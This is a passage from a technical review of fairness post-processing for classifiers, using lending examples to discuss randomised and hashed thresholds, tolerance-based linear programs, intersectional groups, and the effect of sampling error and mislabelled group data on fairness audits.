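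Without any group constraint, limiting the slope lowered the F1 score by widely varying amounts. F1 combines the TPR with the share of positive decisions that are correct. In credit data, a limit of 0.1 lowered F1 only from 0.986 to 0.975. In data on 18,692 law students, even a looser limit of 1 lowered it from 0.680 to 0.587. The program minimises errors, not F1, so part of this drop may not be due to smoothing. The same limit raised the law students' equalised-odds gap from 0.36 to 0.43, so smoothing without a group constraint can make equalised odds worse.

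### Equal chances, different decisions

The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes group thresholds as mainly a tool for group fairness, and says that adding smoothness constraints partly aligns them with individual fairness. Small and colleagues' curves leave two large gaps.

Randomisation can give two applicants different decisions even when they have the same chance of approval. If that chance is c, their decisions differ with probability 2c(1 − c), which is 1/2 when c is 1/2. For example, two white applicants who both score 37.2 have identical chances under the two-line curve, but the lender will approve one and refuse the other 45% of the time. An applicant with that score who can apply three times, with a new draw each time, has a 72% chance of at least one approval.

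Applicants with the same score can also have different chances of approval if they belong to different groups. With the two-line curves, an applicant with a credit score of 30 has a 26% chance of approval if white, 88% if Black, 0% if Asian and 100% if Hispanic. Equalised odds requires such differences when the same score means different things in different groups, but they may be hard to explain to applicants.

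### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

A lender could keep the same approval probabilities but decide each case without a new random draw. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) list reasons why developers want this. Randomised models are hard to test and debug, some people object to them on ethical grounds, and anyone who can try repeatedly can get past them. If a randomised spam filter stops 99% of copies of a message, a spammer can send hundreds and expect a few to get through.

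Randomness that only breaks ties is unnecessary when scores are continuous. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) adds small random noise to predictions to prevent ties at a threshold, and drops the noise when the predictions are already continuous. But equalised odds usually requires randomised decisions even with a continuous score.

The standard way to remove randomness is to approve everyone whose chance of approval is above 1/2. This defeats the purpose of a randomised threshold. Because the chance rises with the score, the rule becomes one fixed threshold per group, which puts each group back on its own ROC curve. The lender who mixed thresholds of 700 and 500 would reject everyone with a 0.4 chance and end up at (0.10, 0.50) instead of (0.30, 0.68).

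Cotter and colleagues recommend hashing instead. A hash function is a formula that scrambles its input into a number that looks random. The computer applies it to the applicant's features, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and approves the applicant if the number is no higher than their assigned chance of approval. The same file always gets the same decision. Across many different files, the numbers are spread evenly, so about 40% of people with a chance of 0.4 are approved.

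Hashing applicants' files works only if the files differ. People with identical files get the same number, so any fixed rule must accept or reject all of them. Cotter and colleagues prove that if a tenth of a group have identical files and the randomised rule gives each of them a 0.4 chance of acceptance, every fixed rule can differ from it by at least 4 percentage points on some measure of error. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) links this limit to a broader finding that randomised rules can outperform every fixed rule when many people share the same predicted probability. A lender who sees only a coarse score would need something else to hash, such as an application number.

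Hashing can also miss the intended approval rate in small groups. If 1,000 repayers with different files each have a 40% chance of approval, the share approved will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 40%. With 30 repayers, the typical error is about 9 points. Independent draws vary just as much, but a hash rule makes the same decisions if the same people apply again.

In experiments on six datasets, Cotter and colleagues trained randomised models whose ROC curves had to be similar for a protected group and the whole population. Approving everyone whose chance of approval was above 1/2 distorted the results on three datasets. In the law school data, this rule changed the fairness measure by 0.11 on new cases, compared with 0.03 for hashing. Each dataset had only one protected attribute with two values, so the experiments did not test intersectional groups.

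### Consistency for similar people

Hashing gives each person a consistent answer, but it doesn't treat similar people consistently. Two applicants whose files differ in one trivial detail get unrelated numbers. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove that this inconsistency can be almost as bad as possible, by constructing cases in which nearly identical people with nearly identical chances of approval get different decisions about half the time. An applicant could also exploit the system by changing an irrelevant detail to get a new number.

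Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar people into clusters and giving everyone in a cluster the same number. Using fewer clusters treats similar people more consistently but makes the group rates less accurate. The developer also has to decide who counts as similar and justify the boundaries between clusters.

They also propose a variant, called variable binning, for models that choose at random among a few fixed rules, as a lender does when mixing thresholds. To imitate a 60% chance of a threshold of 700 and a 40% chance of 500, the lender would order the people in each cluster by some feature, apply 700 to a slice containing about 60% of them and 500 to the rest. When both methods used few bins, variable binning usually matched the randomised model better than hashing in the tests.

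Wu and colleagues show that one shared random number preserves individual fairness perfectly. The lender draws the number once and approves everyone whose chance of approval is at least that high. Two people with chances of 0.40 and 0.45 then get different decisions only if the number falls between them, which happens 5% of the time. But with randomised thresholds, a single draw fixes each group's threshold permanently, so equalised odds would hold only on average over draws that the lender never makes. Drawing one threshold each morning has the same flaw, except that the lender draws again the next day.

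As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing, in which the probability that two people fall into different buckets equals the distance between them. Everyone in a bucket shares a number, so close neighbours usually get the same one, but the numbers vary across the population. In their worked example, distances run from 0 to 1, and two people's original chances differ by no more than the distance between them. With probability at least 3/4, the fixed rule gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05, so almost a quarter of these pairs could still get different decisions. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for protected groups to future work.

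## Allowing small differences between groups

A lender who wants to avoid lotteries can also relax the fairness criterion by setting a tolerance r, the largest difference in FPR or TPR allowed between any two groups. Each group then has its own point on the ROC plot, and all the points must fit inside a square with sides of length r. When r = 0, all groups must share a single point, and when r = 1, there is no constraint.

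### The linear program

Cruz and Hardt find the best set of points with a linear program. The unknowns are FPR_g and TPR_g for every group g. Let u_g be the group's share of all defaulters and v_g its share of all repayers. The lender minimises

c_FP × P(Y = 0) × Σ u_g × FPR_g + c_FN × P(Y = 1) × (1 − Σ v_g × TPR_g)

subject to

(FPR_g, TPR_g) lies in the attainable region of group g, for every group g

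|FPR_g − FPR_h| ≤ r and |TPR_g − TPR_h| ≤ r, for every pair of groups g and h

The two sums are the lender's overall FPR and TPR, so this is the same expected loss as before. Each attainable region is a polygon, so the program needs one linear inequality per edge. Group sizes now matter more than under exact equalised odds, because the square shifts towards the best point of a large group.

Comparing every pair of groups takes 2K(K − 1) inequalities, or 3,120 for 40 groups. Jiang and Dobriban use only 4K, or 160. For each rate, they add one unknown for the centre of the allowed range and require every group's rate to be within r/2 of that centre.

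The next table shows the program's solution for the earlier example of four groups of equal size, with equal costs and half of each group repaying.

| Tolerance | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | Errors, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.167, 0.50) | (0.167, 0.50) | (0.167, 0.50) | (0.167, 0.50) | 33.3% |
| 0.05 | (0.175, 0.60) | (0.175, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.225, 0.55) | 30.3% |
| 0.10 | (0.173, 0.691) | (0.213, 0.691) | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.273, 0.591) | 28.6% |
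| 0.15 | (0.30, 0.85) | (0.30, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.70) | 28.1% |

With no fairness requirement the error rate is 27.5%, so a tolerance of 0.05 removes about half of the error that exact equalised odds adds. Raising the tolerance to 0.10 lowers the error rate by another 1.7 percentage points, and raising it to 0.15 lowers it by only 0.4 more. In any linear program of this kind, the lowest loss is a convex function of r, so each further increase in r of the same size reduces the loss by no more than the last.

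As r rises from 0 to 0.15, the error rate falls from 33.3% to 22.5% in G1 but rises from 33.3% to 35% in G4. The lender uses the whole tolerance, and G4, whose score predicts worst at these thresholds, has the lowest TPR and the highest FPR (level with G3 in the last row). Repayers in G4 still do better than under exact equalised odds, because the share who get loans rises from 50% to 70%. The extra errors in G4 are loans to people who default.

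### Why a tolerance can remove the lottery

A tolerance lets each group stay on its own curve if the curves pass close enough to one another. In the earlier example of three curves, the TPRs at an FPR of 0.30 were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.68. With a tolerance of r = 0.04, the lender can keep a fixed threshold for each group.

Cruz and Hardt show a case in which r = 0.05 puts every group on the upper edge of its attainable region, and write that the solution then needs no randomisation. This is true if the score is smooth. With a coarse score, a group between two corners of its region still needs a mixture of two thresholds. In the four-group example, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves G1 and G2 below their upper edges. At 0.10, all four groups are on their edges, but three are between corners. The groups all reach corners, where one fixed threshold is enough, only when the tolerance rises to 0.15.

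Randomisation can treat identical people differently, so Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, suggest switching it off and adjusting the tolerance for differences between groups instead. The lender then has to accept a known difference, whose size depends on how far apart the curves are.

### A baseline for other methods

Cruz and Hardt developed their program to compare fairness methods at equal levels of disparity. For each comparison they trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 settings each. They took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, solved the program for tolerances at intervals of 0.01, and measured the results on data they had not used to select the model or solve the program. They made eleven such comparisons on six datasets, for a total of the 11,000 models mentioned earlier. Five of the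 datasets came from the American Community Survey, and each of these was used twice, once with four racial groups and once with two.

As described earlier, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the others. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method had produced that model. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped by making the scores more accurate. Developers may therefore still find fairness methods useful as another way to look for a more accurate score before setting the thresholds.

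The equalised-odds gap before any correction depended heavily on the number of groups. On ACSIncome, an income prediction task with 1.6 million records, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups. When the data contained only white and Black people, the gap was 0.16. For a given set of decisions, adding a group can widen the gap but never narrow it. On the other four census tasks, the two-group gap was below 0.10 before any correction, and on two of them it was below 0.01. A test with two groups can therefore be too easy to reveal differences between methods, and a tolerance of 0.05 is a much stricter requirement for 40 groups than for two.

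The program usually took a few seconds to solve, whereas one competing method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Confidence intervals were wide on the smallest dataset, a medical survey of 49,075 people in three groups. This adds to the earlier doubts about applying the finding to small intersectional groups.

### Limiting ratios instead of differences

A difference of 5 percentage points means more when rates are low. If one group has an FPR of 0.01 and another has 0.06, they pass a tolerance of 0.05, although defaulters in the second group are six times as likely to get a loan. Morina and colleagues limit the ratio instead. For every pair of intersectional groups g and h, they require

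e^(−ε) ≤ TPR_g / TPR_h ≤ e^ε

and the same for the FPR. Exact equalised odds corresponds to ε = 0. The American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, applied to approval rates.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. TPRs of 0.99 and 0.96 have a ratio of only 1.03, but the corresponding refusal rates are 1% and 4%, so repayers in the second group are four times as likely to be refused.

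Morina and colleagues give each group a threshold and two probabilities, one for keeping an approval and one for reversing a rejection. They propose two ways of choosing these numbers:

- Sequential optimisation first finds the best threshold for each group without any fairness limit. It then fixes those thresholds and finds the two probabilities with a linear program.
- Overall optimisation searches over the thresholds as well, and solves the linear program for each set of thresholds it tries.

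The sequential method is quicker but can miss better solutions, because the best thresholds without a fairness limit may be poor starting points with one. In the four-group example, its error rate under exact equalised odds would be at least 34.9%, compared with 33.3% at the best common point. The overall method can also fail, because its loss changes in steps as the thresholds move, so the computer has no slope to follow. A lender could avoid the search by using ratio limits in place of r in the program at the start of this section. For a fixed ε, the requirement TPR_g ≤ e^ε × TPR_h is linear in the two rates, so the program could find the best points directly.

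Morina and colleagues tested their methods on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided people into 16 groups by sex, two age bands and four race categories, having merged two of the five race categories listed in their text. The original model had an ε of about 8.14, which means that one group's FPR was over 3,000 times another's, so the model must have made almost no false positives in at least one group.

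They aimed to shrink that ratio by a factor of 400, to an ε of 2.15. All the post-processed rules met this limit on the training data under the simplest estimate of ε.

| Rule | Error rate, training data | Error rate, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Best thresholds with no fairness limit | 14.12% | 14.65% |
| Fixed thresholds only | 15.40% | 15.78% |
| Lottery applied to yes-or-no decisions | 14.23% | 14.70% |
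| Sequential | 14.15% | 14.70% |
| Overall | 14.17% | 14.64% |

Randomised thresholds reduced performance by almost nothing here, while fixed thresholds reduced it by more than a percentage point. But an ε of 2.15 still allows one group's error rate to be 8.6 times another's, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a strict limit would reduce performance. The search was also imperfect, because the overall method can choose the sequential solution and yet did slightly worse than it on the training data. Imperfect search may also explain some of the extra loss from fixed thresholds.

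### When the lender does not know the group

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group, but Xian and Zhao offer a method that can work without this information. It starts with two predictions for each applicant, the expected cost of each possible decision and the probability of belonging to each group. It then picks the decision d with the lowest value of

expected cost of d + Σ P(applicant belongs to group k) × w(d, k)

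The weights w come from a linear program with a tolerance for differences between groups. If too few members of a group receive a decision, the group's weight reduces the loss assigned to that decision for people who probably belong to the group. For equalised odds, each group k combines a protected group with a true outcome, such as Black women who will repay. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant belongs to such a group when it makes the decision, so it needs a probability of membership even if it knows the applicant's race and sex.

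When the lender knows the protected group and the decision is yes or no, the rule reduces to one threshold per group, with random noise added to the score. Adding noise has the same effect as drawing the threshold from a continuous range, so this is a form of preferential randomisation. A group whose ROC curve is too high gets more noise, which lowers its curve.

When a model cannot use the protected attribute, errors in predicting group membership matter most at small tolerances. Xian and Zhao prove an upper limit on the extra loss that contains the factor e/(r + e), where r is the tolerance and e measures the error in the group predictions. With e = 0.05, this factor is 1/3 at a tolerance of 0.10 and 5/6 at a tolerance of 0.01. In their experiments, accuracy fell faster as the tolerance approached zero, and a smaller tolerance did not always produce a smaller gap on new data. Models that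 could use the protected attribute were generally more accurate and usually reached smaller gaps.

These experiments also included methods that build fairness into training, which sometimes achieved higher accuracy but usually could not make the gaps as small as post-processing could. This differs somewhat from Cruz and Hardt's result, but the tests also differed. Xian and Zhao withheld the protected attribute in their main comparison, while Cruz and Hardt set a threshold for each known group.

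The groups may also overlap. A lender could list women, Black people and people over 60 as three groups, and a Black woman of 65 would belong to all of them. Listing only these groups keeps the program small but allows fairness gerrymandering. Listing the intersections too would prevent this, but each needs its own entry, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For 40 intersectional groups, equalised odds needs 80 combinations of group and outcome, and 160 weights for the two possible decisions. One more yes-or-no attribute doubles both numbers. Xian and Zhao suggest replacing the single large program with an iterative search like that of Kearns and colleagues, but they leave this to future work. Each of their experiments used one protected attribute with at most five groups.

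### Several criteria at once

A tolerance also makes it possible to combine criteria that conflict when they must hold exactly. Jiang and Dobriban imposed four criteria together on ACSIncome with five groups: equal TPRs, equal FPRs, equal approval rates (demographic parity) and equal shares of positive decisions that are correct (predictive parity). They set each tolerance to 0.05 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. The table compares their method with Xian and Zhao's, which Jiang and Dobriban configured for equalised odds alone.

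| | Original model | Equalised odds alone | All four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Largest TPR gap | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Largest FPR gap | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Largest gap in approval rates | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Largest gap in correct positive decisions | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Enforcing equalised odds alone widened the predictive parity gap from 0.23 to 0.33. Enforcing all four criteria lowered accuracy by ten points. A better algorithm could hardly have avoided this loss, because a rule that Jiang and Dobriban fitted directly to the test data also reached only 0.69. On COMPAS, with two groups, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61 under all four criteria and to 0.67 under equalised odds alone. The smaller dataset made it harder to keep differences within the tolerance, and the method aimed at equalised odds left a gap of 0.09 in true positive rates.

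Predictive parity limits a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the decisions, which makes the program nonlinear. Fixing the centre of the allowed range for that ratio makes the program linear again, so the software tries a grid of centres and solves one linear program for each. If no solution meets a set of tolerances, the software multiplies them all by the smallest factor that makes a solution possible, which was typically about 1.04. Equalised odds on its own never needs this scaling, since approving everyone always satisfies it.

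Limiting the gaps between groups in some rates can leave a large gap in a rate that has no limit. In a second ACSIncome experiment, Jiang and Dobriban allowed gaps of 0.10 in the TPR, in the share of positive decisions that are correct and in the share of negative decisions that are wrong, but set no limit on the FPR gap. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the FPR gap grew from 0.09 to 0.57.

They report interventions on only about 3% of people in ACSIncome and 6% in COMPAS with all four criteria, but they count changes from a base rule that already uses group thresholds, not from the original model's decisions. Each changed decision can reduce the number of correct decisions by at most one, so a fall in accuracy from 0.79 to 0.69 requires changes to at least 10% of the original decisions.

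### Fairness at every threshold

The methods so far fix each group's decision rule for one set of costs. If the lender later wants to approve more people, it has to solve the program again. FROC, the method of Vummintala and colleagues, instead brings the entire ROC curves of two groups close together, so that the lender can change its level of strictness without breaking the fairness limit. At every step along the curves, the groups must satisfy

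|FPR₁ − FPR₂| + |TPR₁ − TPR₂| ≤ ε

This is stricter than limiting each difference to ε separately. On the ROC plot, it allows a diamond of points around a given point, while the separate limits allow a square.

The algorithm leaves the lower curve unchanged and samples matching points from both curves. It draws the diamond around each point on the lower curve. If the upper curve passes through the diamond, the algorithm moves the upper group's point along its curve to the edge of the diamond. Otherwise it moves the point down to the diamond's top or left corner, whichever loses less area under the curve. The lender reaches the new points with the score-blind lottery described earlier. Vummintala and colleagues prove that this method keeps the area as large as possible, under assumptions about how the points and curves line up.

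On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and a logistic regression model, the largest distance between the two curves was 0.08. Reducing it to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, and the loss was at most 2% across all the experiments.

FROC assumes that one group's ROC curve is above the other's. Vummintala and colleagues found crossings only where the FPR was at most 0.2 or the TPR was at least 0.5, and they argue that practitioners rarely work in those regions. This claim is doubtful, because the Adult model of Morina and colleagues had an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.55, which puts it in both regions. Extending the method to intersectional groups would also be difficult, because there may be no single curve that is lowest throughout. In the four-group example, G3 has the lowest curve up to an FPR of 1/6, and G4 has the lowest after that.

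### Tolerances that depend on group size

How much difference a tolerance allows between groups depends heavily on how it measures disparity. In the 2026 method of Němeček and colleagues, which trains a new model while searching for the worst-treated group, one limit multiplies the difference between a group's FPR and the overall FPR by the share of all applicants who are defaulters in that group. The result must not exceed γ. With γ = 0.01, the FPR of a group whose defaulters make up 10% of all applicants may differ from the overall FPR by up to 10 percentage points, while that of a group whose defaulters make up 1% may differ by any amount.

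Weighted limits on the intersections do not carry over to single attributes, so the method searches every group defined by one or more attributes. Two sexes, five races and four age bands give 89 such groups, of which 40 are full intersections. The other 49 include women as a whole and Black women of all ages.

Němeček and colleagues also consider two measures of unequal approval: the weighted gap in approval rates that Kearns and colleagues use, and the difference between a group's share of approved applicants and its share of rejected applicants. They prove that the worst-treated group is always the same under both measures, but the values differ. If the lender approves 10% of applicants, the second measure is about 11 times as large as the first, so a limit of 0.05 that is lax for the first could be strict for the second.

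## Estimating error rates for small intersectional groups

A tolerance limits the difference between groups' true error rates, but a lender can only estimate those rates from past cases. Suppose a group's true TPR at some threshold is 0.60, and the lender has records of 50 people in the group who repaid. The share of them above the threshold varies from sample to sample. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance error, is

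√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n) = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.07

Here n is the number of repayers in the group, and halving the standard error takes four times as many. The standard error of the FPR has the same formula, with defaulters in place of repayers. If only 10 people in the group defaulted, an FPR of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.14.

Suppose 40 groups have 50 repayers each and all have a true TPR of 0.60. Each estimated TPR then has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 0.3, because 40 independent draws from a normal distribution span about 4.3 standard deviations on average.

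Fitting the thresholds to the data hides this error but doesn't remove it. The lender could set each group's threshold so that exactly 30 of its 50 past repayers qualify, which would make every TPR 0.60 on the fitting data. The groups' true rates at those thresholds would still span about 0.3, because each threshold depends on which 50 people happened to be in the records. If the lender checked the thresholds on 50 new repayers per group, sampling error in the new data would widen the observed gap to about 0.4 on average.

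Xian and Zhao prove an upper limit on how far the gap among new people can exceed the tolerance. Apart from a factor that grows with the number of groups, the limit is proportional to 1/(s√N), where N is the size of the fitting sample and s is the population share of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as Black women who default. If s halves, the lender needs four times as much data to keep the same guarantee. Judging by the standard error, twice as much would be enough, so the guarantee is probably too pessimistic for small groups.

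*FaiREE* (2022) accounts for sampling error when choosing thresholds. For a pair of candidate thresholds, it calculates an upper limit on the probability that the true TPR or FPR gap exceeds the tolerance, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The lender can then discard pairs whose limit is too high. The published formula covers two groups with one fixed threshold each.

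### Disparities that arise by chance

Chance errors do not cancel out when an auditor summarises them as a gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, are too large on average. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

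An auditor can therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy, 0.80. Unlike the uncorrected estimates, the corrected ones centred on zero, the correct value.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the result for each, which adds sampling error to that already in the data. In 1,000 trials of the same simulation, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true value for either the uncorrected or the corrected variance. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of error, the intervals contained it in 99.7% of trials.

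They also tested a model that predicted income in the Adult census data. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear TPR differences by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The data therefore could not rule out that the model treated the groups equally, though this doesn't prove that it did. The correction estimates only the overall spread, so a lender cannot use it to find out which group's threshold is wrong.

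### How one group can lower the common point

Sampling error affects the common point more than it would affect an average, because the common point depends on the minimum over the groups' curves. Suppose that at an FPR of 0.30, all 40 groups have a true maximum TPR of 0.60. With 50 repayers per group, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.45. A lender who keeps the FPR at 0.30 will therefore choose a common TPR of 0.45 and use lotteries to bring the other 39 groups down to it.

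If the lender uses Fairlearn's score-blind lottery, a group with an estimated TPR of 0.60 ends up with a true TPR of 0.45, and a group whose TPR was overestimated at 0.75 ends up at 0.40. The group with the lowest estimate gets no lottery, so its true TPR stays at 0.60. The lottery creates a disparity of 20 percentage points where there was none, and the lender refuses many more repayers in almost every group.

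Small samples can also make a curve look too good. For example, a group might have only one repayer and one defaulter in the data, and a score unrelated to repayment. Half the time the repayer has the higher score, and the estimated curve shows perfect prediction. Otherwise the curve falls below the diagonal, and the upper edge of its convex hull is the diagonal. The estimated edge is therefore never too low and is often far too high. This bias is smaller in larger samples, but the hull still tends to follow upward bumps in the curve that are due to chance.

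### Smoothed, bootstrap and Bayesian estimates

Morina and colleagues compare three ways of estimating rates in sparse groups. The smoothed estimate adds small constants α and β to the counts. For the TPR it is

(approved repayers + α) / (all repayers + α + β)

The bootstrap recalculates this for many resampled datasets and averages the results. The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution for each group's rate and updates it with the data. If the prior is Beta(α, β), the updated distribution is Beta(α + approved repayers, β + refused repayers), and the computer draws many possible rates from it.

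The next table applies these methods to one group in which the lender approved 30 of 50 repayers and another in which it approved none of the three repayers.

| Method | 30 of 50 approved | 0 of 3 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted TPR | 0.60 | 0 |
| Smoothed, α = β = 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| Smoothed, α = β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 95% bootstrap interval, no smoothing | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0 to 0 |
| 95% Bayesian interval, α = β = 1 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.60 |

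The choice of method hardly matters for the larger group, but the smoothing constants determine the estimate for the group of three. The FPR ratio of over 3,000 that Morina and colleagues found in the Adult data may well have come from these constants, because without them a group with no false positives has no finite ratio. The bootstrap makes the smallest group's estimate look certain when it isn't, since all three people were refused and every resample of them contains only refusals. About 5% of resampled datasets would leave out all three. Of these methods, only the Bayesian interval shows how little the lender knows about this group.

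Morina and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial data with six groups, one of which made up 5% of the population. The Bayesian estimate of the ratio between the groups' rates of positive outcomes had the lowest mean squared error at every sample size. With small samples, the bootstrap did slightly worse than simple smoothing.

The true rates of the groups in that test ranged from 5% to 95%. But when groups are alike, the Bayesian method can exaggerate disparities for the reason Lum and colleagues give. If the lender approved exactly 30 of 50 repayers in each of 40 groups, the highest and lowest rates in each draw would still differ by about 0.3, and averaging this gap over many draws would not reduce it.

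### Borrowing information from other groups

A lender can reduce this noise by assuming that groups resemble one another to some extent. A simple version pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = v / (v + squared standard error)

where v is the variance of the true rates between groups. Suppose those rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around an overall TPR of 0.60. A group with 50 repayers and an observed TPR of 0.45 gets an estimate of 0.55. If the group has only 10 repayers, the estimate is 0.59. Over many groups this reduces the average error and makes it less likely that one unlucky sample will set the common point. But if the lender really does treat a small group much worse than the others, the estimate will conceal most of the difference.

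*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses regression to share information between groups, and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. It also tests how well different regressions fit, which can help explain why performance varies. But a regression that adds separate effects for race and sex, with no term for their combination, would miss the fairness gerrymandering described earlier, in which average rates are equal across races and across sexes.

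Merging groups is a cruder way to share information. The merged groups have a common threshold and a larger sample, but the lender no longer checks for differences between them. The method of Morina and colleagues has three parameters per group, or 120 for 40 groups, and they suggest making some groups share a threshold if it overfits. They saw no overfitting in their experiments, but they used a very loose fairness limit.

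### Tests that adapt to group size

Auditors often apply the same limit, such as a gap of 10 percentage points, to groups of every size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could explain the gap between a group and everyone outside it. They count the positive and negative decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which relies on the normal distribution. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval. In both cases they report a violation if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

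The small-sample method matters because the Wald test can be badly overconfident. When nobody in a group receives a positive decision, the estimated rate is 0, so the Wald formula gives it a standard error of 0 as well. One group in the Adult data consisted of two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The Wald and bootstrap intervals both put their rate of positive predictions between 19 and 20 percentage points below everyone else's, while the Bayesian interval ran from 19 points below to 49 points above.

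Some groups are too small for the test to detect any violation. If 90% of the population receives a negative decision, a group whose members all receive negative decisions must have at least 35 members before Ferrara and colleagues can conclude that it is at a disadvantage. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this a "no-power zone". A lender that corrected only statistically significant gaps would therefore leave the gaps for the smallest groups uncorrected, however large they were.

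Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Without an adjustment for the number of tests, testing two error rates in each of 40 groups at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms on average, even if the lender treated every group identically. Ferrara and colleagues focus on approval rates but also test equal opportunity, where the intervals are wider because the test uses only people with a positive outcome. They leave tests of other criteria to future work.

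Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the burden of proof strongly affects whether a model passes an audit. They require every group's performance to reach a minimum level, rather than requiring groups to perform equally. An optimistic auditor passes a model unless the data show that some group is below the minimum. A pessimistic auditor passes it only if the data show that every group is above the minimum. With a minimum TPR of 0.60 and the paper's formula, a group of 50 repayers needs 25 approvals to pass the optimistic test and 36 to pass the pessimistic one. A group of 10 needs 4 and 9, respectively.

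The pessimistic test protects small groups better, but a lender may be unable to pass it without more data. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for tiny groups. For example, if a group has only one repayer and the lender approved that person, the estimated standard error is 0 and the lender passes even the pessimistic test for that group.

### Weighting disparities by group size

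Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size, so noisy estimates from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for the groups that may need protection most. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group too small in the data for the criterion to protect could still be large in the population.

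Weighting each group's gap by the group's size allows larger gaps for small groups than sampling error justifies. A group one-hundredth the size of another has a standard error 10 times as large, but the weighting allows it a gap 100 times as large. Ferrara and colleagues compared the weighted gaps with their own significance tests on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, and found that no single limit on the weighted gap separated the statistically significant disparities from the rest.

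Weighting can also discourage a lender from collecting data. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a model's performance is 0.15 for a group that makes up 1% of the data and 0.85 overall. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01. If the lender collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20%, and the model's performance stays the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and exceeds the limit. Němeček and colleagues, who use these weighted criteria, accept that neglecting small groups is a weakness but argue that checking every group with enough data is still worthwhile.

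### Missing or wrong group labels

So far, we have assumed that the lender knows which group each person belongs to. Errors in these labels distort estimates most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 100,000 applicants, and the records wrongly place 2% of everyone else in it. The recorded group then contains 1,000 real members and 1,980 other people. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the gap between the group's recorded TPR and other people's TPR will be only about a third of the true gap.

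Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked when such data are still good enough for post-processing. They studied two groups and a model that gives yes-or-no decisions. The lender uses error-prone labels to calculate the lottery but knows each person's true group when it makes a decision. Post-processing is then guaranteed not to widen the TPR or FPR gap under two conditions:

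- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group label are unrelated to the model's decision.
- For each outcome, the share of wrong labels in one group plus the share in the other is at most 1, and neither share is 1.

If the first condition holds and the sum in the second is below 1, any existing gap shrinks. This guarantee does not account for sampling error.

In a simplified case, two groups have equal numbers of repayers and TPRs of 0.90 and 0.60, but 20% of the group labels in each are wrong at random. The recorded TPRs are therefore 0.84 and 0.66. To equalise them, the lender turns down 21% of the people it would have approved in the first group, which lowers that group's true TPR to 0.71 and the true gap from 0.30 to 0.11. The correction is in the right direction but too small, because mislabelling makes the groups look more alike than they are. If half the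 labels were wrong, the lender would see no gap and change nothing.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can fail if either condition does not hold. In experiments on Adult, they gave wrong labels only to people whose outcome the model had predicted incorrectly, which violates the first condition. Even a moderate number of errors then greatly increased the disparity. A lender could violate the first condition by guessing applicants' race partly from their postcode if the credit score also depends on where they live.

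In a test on 1,885 people surveyed about drug use, Awasthi and colleagues predicted gender from two personality traits and were wrong 40% of the time. Post-processing with the predicted gender reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065 for amphetamine use but raised it from 0.052 to 0.073 for cannabis use. They attribute the increase to sampling error, because the gap for cannabis also grew when they used people's true gender. They expect that their results can be extended to more than two groups but have not proved it, and the case where labels are also wrong at the time of the decision remains open.

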